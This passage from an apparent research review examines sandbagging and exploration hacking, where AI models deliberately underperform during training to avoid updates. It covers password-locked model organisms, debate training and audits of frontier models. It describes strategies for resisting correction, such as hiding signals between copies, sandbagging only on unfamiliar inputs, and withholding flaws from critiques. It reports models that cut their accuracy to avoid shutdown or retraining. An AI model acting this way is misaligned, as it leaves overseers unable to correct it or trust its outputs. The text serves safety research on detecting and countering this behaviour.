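The last two make locked models easier to unlock than real ones. The first probably does too, because a behaviour with many triggers can survive in situations that training missed. A locked critic has practised writing good critiques and only has to stop suppressing them. A model that learned about an obscure vulnerability while reading code may never have practised explaining one, so even if it mentions the flaw, its explanation may be too clumsy to convince the judge.

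Locked models also represent only part of the problem, because they hide abilities they already have. Redwood Research distinguishes this from failing to develop an ability, which it calls not living up to potential. It puts generating training signals, which is what debaters do, mainly in the second category. The model organism closest to that category is the biology model that Jang and colleagues trained with a search tool. It kept learning only on questions without the evaluation tag.

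The safety case needs debaters that perform near their best, which includes learning to make new arguments. An experiment that restores a locked skill shows that debate training can recover an ability the model already had, but it gives little evidence about whether a model that holds back would go on to learn something new.

### Motives, prompts and fine-tuning

An instruction to underperform is a poor substitute for a motive to do so, because training can teach the model to ignore the instruction. In this respect, testing debate on instructed models makes it look more effective than it is.

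The instruction can also bias the test the other way. It reminds the debaters on every health question to hold back, whereas a misaligned model would have to think of holding back unprompted and might sometimes just answer. If generalisation splitting comes from reasoning about the instruction, constant reminders could make the splitting worse than in a model with its own motive. The slow recovery that Brown and colleagues observed might then overstate how hard it is to recover performance from a misaligned model.

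Another concern is that locks made by fine-tuning may be easy to undo because the extra training is brief. Jang and colleagues say this is one reason their model organisms responded so well to noise and to good demonstrations. Greenblatt and colleagues locked tiny models from the start, and their results suggest that such locks are harder to remove, though not by a huge margin. A disposition formed throughout a large model's training could be even harder to remove, but no experiment has measured how much harder.

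Jang and colleagues also report that making model organisms that reliably resisted reinforcement learning without changing in other ways took careful design and a lot of iteration. A model is therefore unlikely to become this resistant by accident. But they worked with models of 14 billion parameters, and a more capable model might find a durable strategy without help. They also tested resistance on only one model family, with one implementation of one training algorithm, so resistance that held in their experiments might fail under longer or more varied training.

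### When a strategic model would slip

Redwood Research's 2025 analysis examines when a model that wants to underperform could keep doing so despite training against it. The easiest thing to hide is something the model knows exactly and would never produce by chance, such as a secret signal between two copies of itself. Each copy can hide the signal just by not producing it.

Holding back loses a model more reward when useful actions resemble one another. If a good action and a mediocre one are similar enough, rewarding the mediocre one can also make the good one more likely. To keep avoiding the good action, the model may then have to avoid similar ones too. For example, a critic hiding a vulnerability might have to avoid every remark about that part of the code, because a reward for a vague complaint could lead it step by step to the precise one. The more remarks it avoids, the more reward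 it gives up and the easier the omission is to notice.

Partial credit makes this gradual approach more likely. Jang and colleagues found it harder to build resistant organisms for programming tasks with several test cases than for multiple-choice questions. Different faulty programs pass different tests, so some attempts always earn more than others, and training can reinforce those attempts. A win-or-lose verdict gives less credit for partial success, but a judge that graded critiques on a scale might put similar pressure on a critic, as long as the grades tracked the quality of the critique.

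A strategic critic also has to guess what its overseers know. In its notes on countermeasures, Redwood Research considers a critic that withholds a flaw because it thinks no person could find it, when people had actually planted it. Overseers can then train the critic on a critique that names the flaw. This correction could spread to other flaws it withheld for the same reason, including ones that people really can't find, though how far it would spread is an open question. A password-locked critic makes no guesses about its overseers, so tests on it don't cover this way of recovering its performance.

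A model might try to stop the correction from spreading to other inputs. Redwood Research describes a model that sandbags only when an input doesn't look like something developers would have demonstrations for. Training on demonstrations would then teach it which inputs to treat as exceptions and leave its general policy intact. This would be difficult, because the model has to identify the right inputs and act on that judgement before it starts writing. It would be easier if the demonstrations were obviously not the model's own work.

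Redwood Research is highly uncertain about how hard sandbagging will be to prevent and expects the difficulty to vary by task. It is pessimistic about getting models to reveal secret signals. It is less worried about models that deliberately fail to develop abilities, since a model that doesn't know which actions will work can't easily avoid them all. Most of its countermeasures rely on the model making mistakes and on training that can make good use of a few of them. It thinks long written reasoning probably makes sandbagging harder to prevent, and that reasoning in internal states nobody can read would be worse.

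In debate, the hardest case for training would be two copies of a model that both know about a specific flaw and would never mention it by chance. Training should be much easier when the copies debate an open question and neither knows the winning argument. The multiple-choice experiments don't match either case very well, because a debater may know exactly which letter to avoid and still pick it by chance.

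### The case for simple stand-ins

Brown and colleagues argue that a model's reason for sandbagging does not directly affect whether the sandbagging survives training. A model might sandbag to get deployed, because it is playing a character that lacks the ability, or because someone gave it a password lock. They think survival depends only on whether one of the stages by which training corrects behaviour breaks down. If so, a password-locked model can be a fair test even though it has no motive for sandbagging. Researchers can also argue that a method that fails on a crude lock is unlikely to be safe against a model that sandbags more cleverly.

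The claim about motives holds for the question of whether training has anything to reinforce, because a critique that the model never writes earns no reward, whatever the model's reason for not writing it. Generalisation splitting also supports the claim, because the instructed debaters were bad at sandbagging and their underperformance still faded slowly, without a competent strategy or any knowledge of the training.

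The effect of an update depends partly on how the model produced its answer. Two models could give the same answers equally often and earn the same rewards, yet change differently on other questions because they reached those answers through different internal processes. In generalisation splitting, improvements on other subjects began to carry over to health questions when the researchers removed the instruction, so what the debaters were reasoning about evidently affected how far a correction spread.

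A real motive could even be easier to remove than a narrow lock. Brown and colleagues suggest that when a model has one overall goal and one strategy, training that corrects its sandbagging in one place is more likely to remove it everywhere, because the same mechanism produces all of it. A model that sandbags on several topics for separate reasons could be corrected on one and continue on the others. The contrast between Cedar and Oak in the auditing game fits this pattern. A misaligned critic could be like either, depending on whether its goal is to hide all of its capabilities or only a few.

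A good argument supports the claim about cleverer opponents. If the rule "accept every health claim" survives debate training, a capable model could adopt that rule and should be able to last at least as long as the lock, since its options include everything the lock does. This assumes that the model can follow the rule as consistently as a lock that researchers installed over hundreds of training steps. A model that had to decide on the rule again in each debate might forget it, doubt it or explain it aloud. The argument is therefore weaker for models that can't carry out a plan reliably, and researchers need to know whether current models can.

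### Evidence from models that nobody locked

Jang and colleagues looked for exploration hacking in frontier models without training them to do it. They divide the behaviour into five components, each of which requires the ones before it:

1. The model recognises that it is in reinforcement learning and that its scored outputs will change it.
2. It tends to reason strategically about its situation.
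3. It can work out an effective plan.
4. It acts on the plan consistently.
5. Its behaviour survives the training.

Locked models help researchers study the last component. The audit concentrated on the three in the middle.

In one set of tests, models answered questions about hazardous biology and virology after reading that a strong performance would lead to shutdown or retraining. The full prompt also described the training process, encouraged strategic thinking and included a way to underperform. The minimal prompt mentioned only that the models were in training. Compared with a control prompt that didn't mention training, the full prompt cut Gemini 3.0 Pro's accuracy by up to about 58 percentage points and Claude Sonnet 4.5's by about 45.

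With minimal prompting, most models answered honestly, refused, or gave wrong answers to avoid spreading dangerous information. Another model, Claude Sonnet 4, read their reasoning and sorted the responses by motive. It counted a response as exploration hacking only if the model that gave it was trying to avoid a training update. Even under stronger prompting, most models that held back did so for other reasons.

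The 58-point drop shows that a frontier model can underperform severely when someone gives it a reason and a method. The fully prompted model therefore closely resembles the instructed debaters, and its drop is weak evidence that it would underperform unprompted.

In another task, closer to a critic's job, models had to assess several versions of a filter for harmful content while playing a character who saw AI safety measures as obstacles to progress. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3.0 Pro often reasoned about avoiding training updates when the prompt gave them enough information. Most other models ignored the character or held back without such reasoning, and exploration hacking was rare under minimal prompting.

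The results changed when models found out about the training for themselves. Jang and colleagues gave 12 models a neutral prompt and put information about the training in files that the models could read while they worked on virology questions. Each condition had 20 trials per model, or 240 in total. Claude Sonnet 4 labelled 56 trials (23.3%) as exploration hacking when the files gave full information, 45 (18.8%) when they gave part of it and 43 (17.9%) when they gave the least.

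The difference between the highest and lowest rates is 5.4 points, with a standard error of about 3.7 if the trials are independent, so it could easily be chance. Adding encouragement and a strategy to the files made little measurable difference. Jang and colleagues conclude that current models don't exploration hack spontaneously. That conclusion fits the tests with minimal prompting better than the file tests, where more than one trial in six received the label even with the least information. However, researchers wrote those files to raise the subject, and virology gives a model an honest reason to withhold answers, which a judge could mistake for a strategic one.

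The averages also don't show how consistently any single model held back. If all 12 models had contributed equally to the 23.3%, each would have held back in less than a quarter of its trials. Training would then correct them easily, because almost every group of eight attempts would include some at full effort. If just three models had accounted for all 56 trials, they would have held back 93% of the time, and only about 42% of groups would include an attempt at full effort. Jang and colleagues report that the rates varied between models and that the same models scored highest in both settings, so the actual distribution lies somewhere between these two cases.

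The researchers identify acting on a plan to underperform as the weak point. Many models read the files and reasoned about what a high score would mean for them, then answered normally. The audit involved no training, so it can't show whether the models that did underperform would have continued to do so under training.

The researchers supplied the incentive, as Tice and colleagues did with the note about deployment they showed to Mistral Large, but at least part of the response was the model's own. Taylor and colleagues think today's models probably could not sandbag undetectably without specific training, though they say they can't give strong assurances. Developers have released more capable models since these studies, so the rates may have changed.

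### What a pass or a failure implies

How much a test should change anyone's mind depends on whether the stand-in model is easier or harder to correct than a misaligned model. Suppose a team initially thinks there is a 50% chance that debate training would correct a misaligned debater. The table shows how that figure changes under Bayes' rule, using invented probabilities.

| Stand-in | Chance it recovers if debate would correct a misaligned model | Chance it recovers if debate would not | Confidence after recovery | Confidence after failure |
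|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easier to correct | 95% | 70% | 58% | 14% |
| Harder to correct | 40% | 5% | 89% | 39% |

If the stand-in is easier to correct than a misaligned model that holds back, its recovery is weak evidence that training would work on the misaligned model, because the stand-in would probably have recovered either way. Failure is much stronger evidence that training would not work. Most of the differences above suggest that lightly locked and instructed debaters are easier to correct. A model with a deeply installed fixed rule may be harder to correct, in which case recovery is the more informative result. Readers therefore need to know which case a model likely falls into, as well as whether it passed or failed.

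A failure of training is also stronger evidence than a success. To rule out exploration hacking, the developer has to argue that no available strategy would let a debater hold back through training. A single strategy that survives training is a counterexample to that claim, but defeating one strategy leaves the others untested. A surviving strategy counts only if the hidden ability is still there at the end of training, an unlocked model improved under the same conditions, and a real model could follow the strategy.

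A run of successes can still support a statistical claim. If debate training fails on a fraction f of organisms, the chance of seeing no failures in n independent tests is (1 − f)^n. Setting this equal to 5% gives the highest failure rate that is still compatible with the result at 95% confidence:

f = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

The approximation works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3.

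| Organisms tested, with no failures | Exact upper bound on failure rate | 3/n |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 26% | 30% |
| 30 | 9.5% | 10% |
| 100 | 3.0% | 3% |
| 300 | 1.0% | 1% |

A method that fails on one organism in four could still succeed on ten in a row. Taylor and Bloom similarly note that they couldn't estimate detection rates from their own study because it had only ten organisms and one team of auditors.

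The formula also assumes that the organisms are independent draws from the population the team cares about. Ten copies of the same model with the same lock and different random seeds are closer to one organism than to ten. Both sandbagging models in the final auditing game came from Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, so they may share weaknesses that other models lack.

Adding more organisms doesn't help with kinds of sandbagging that aren't in the sample. Suppose a share u of the real cases are unlike any organism the team has tested. Debate training might fail on all of them, so the bound on the overall failure rate becomes

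u + (1 − u) × 3/n

If u is 20%, then 100 successes give a bound of 22.4% and 1,000 successes give 20.2%. These bounds assume that the real cases turn up at random. But a misaligned model that understood its training could look for a strategy that the tests had missed, and u would then be close to 100% even if such strategies were rare among the organisms.
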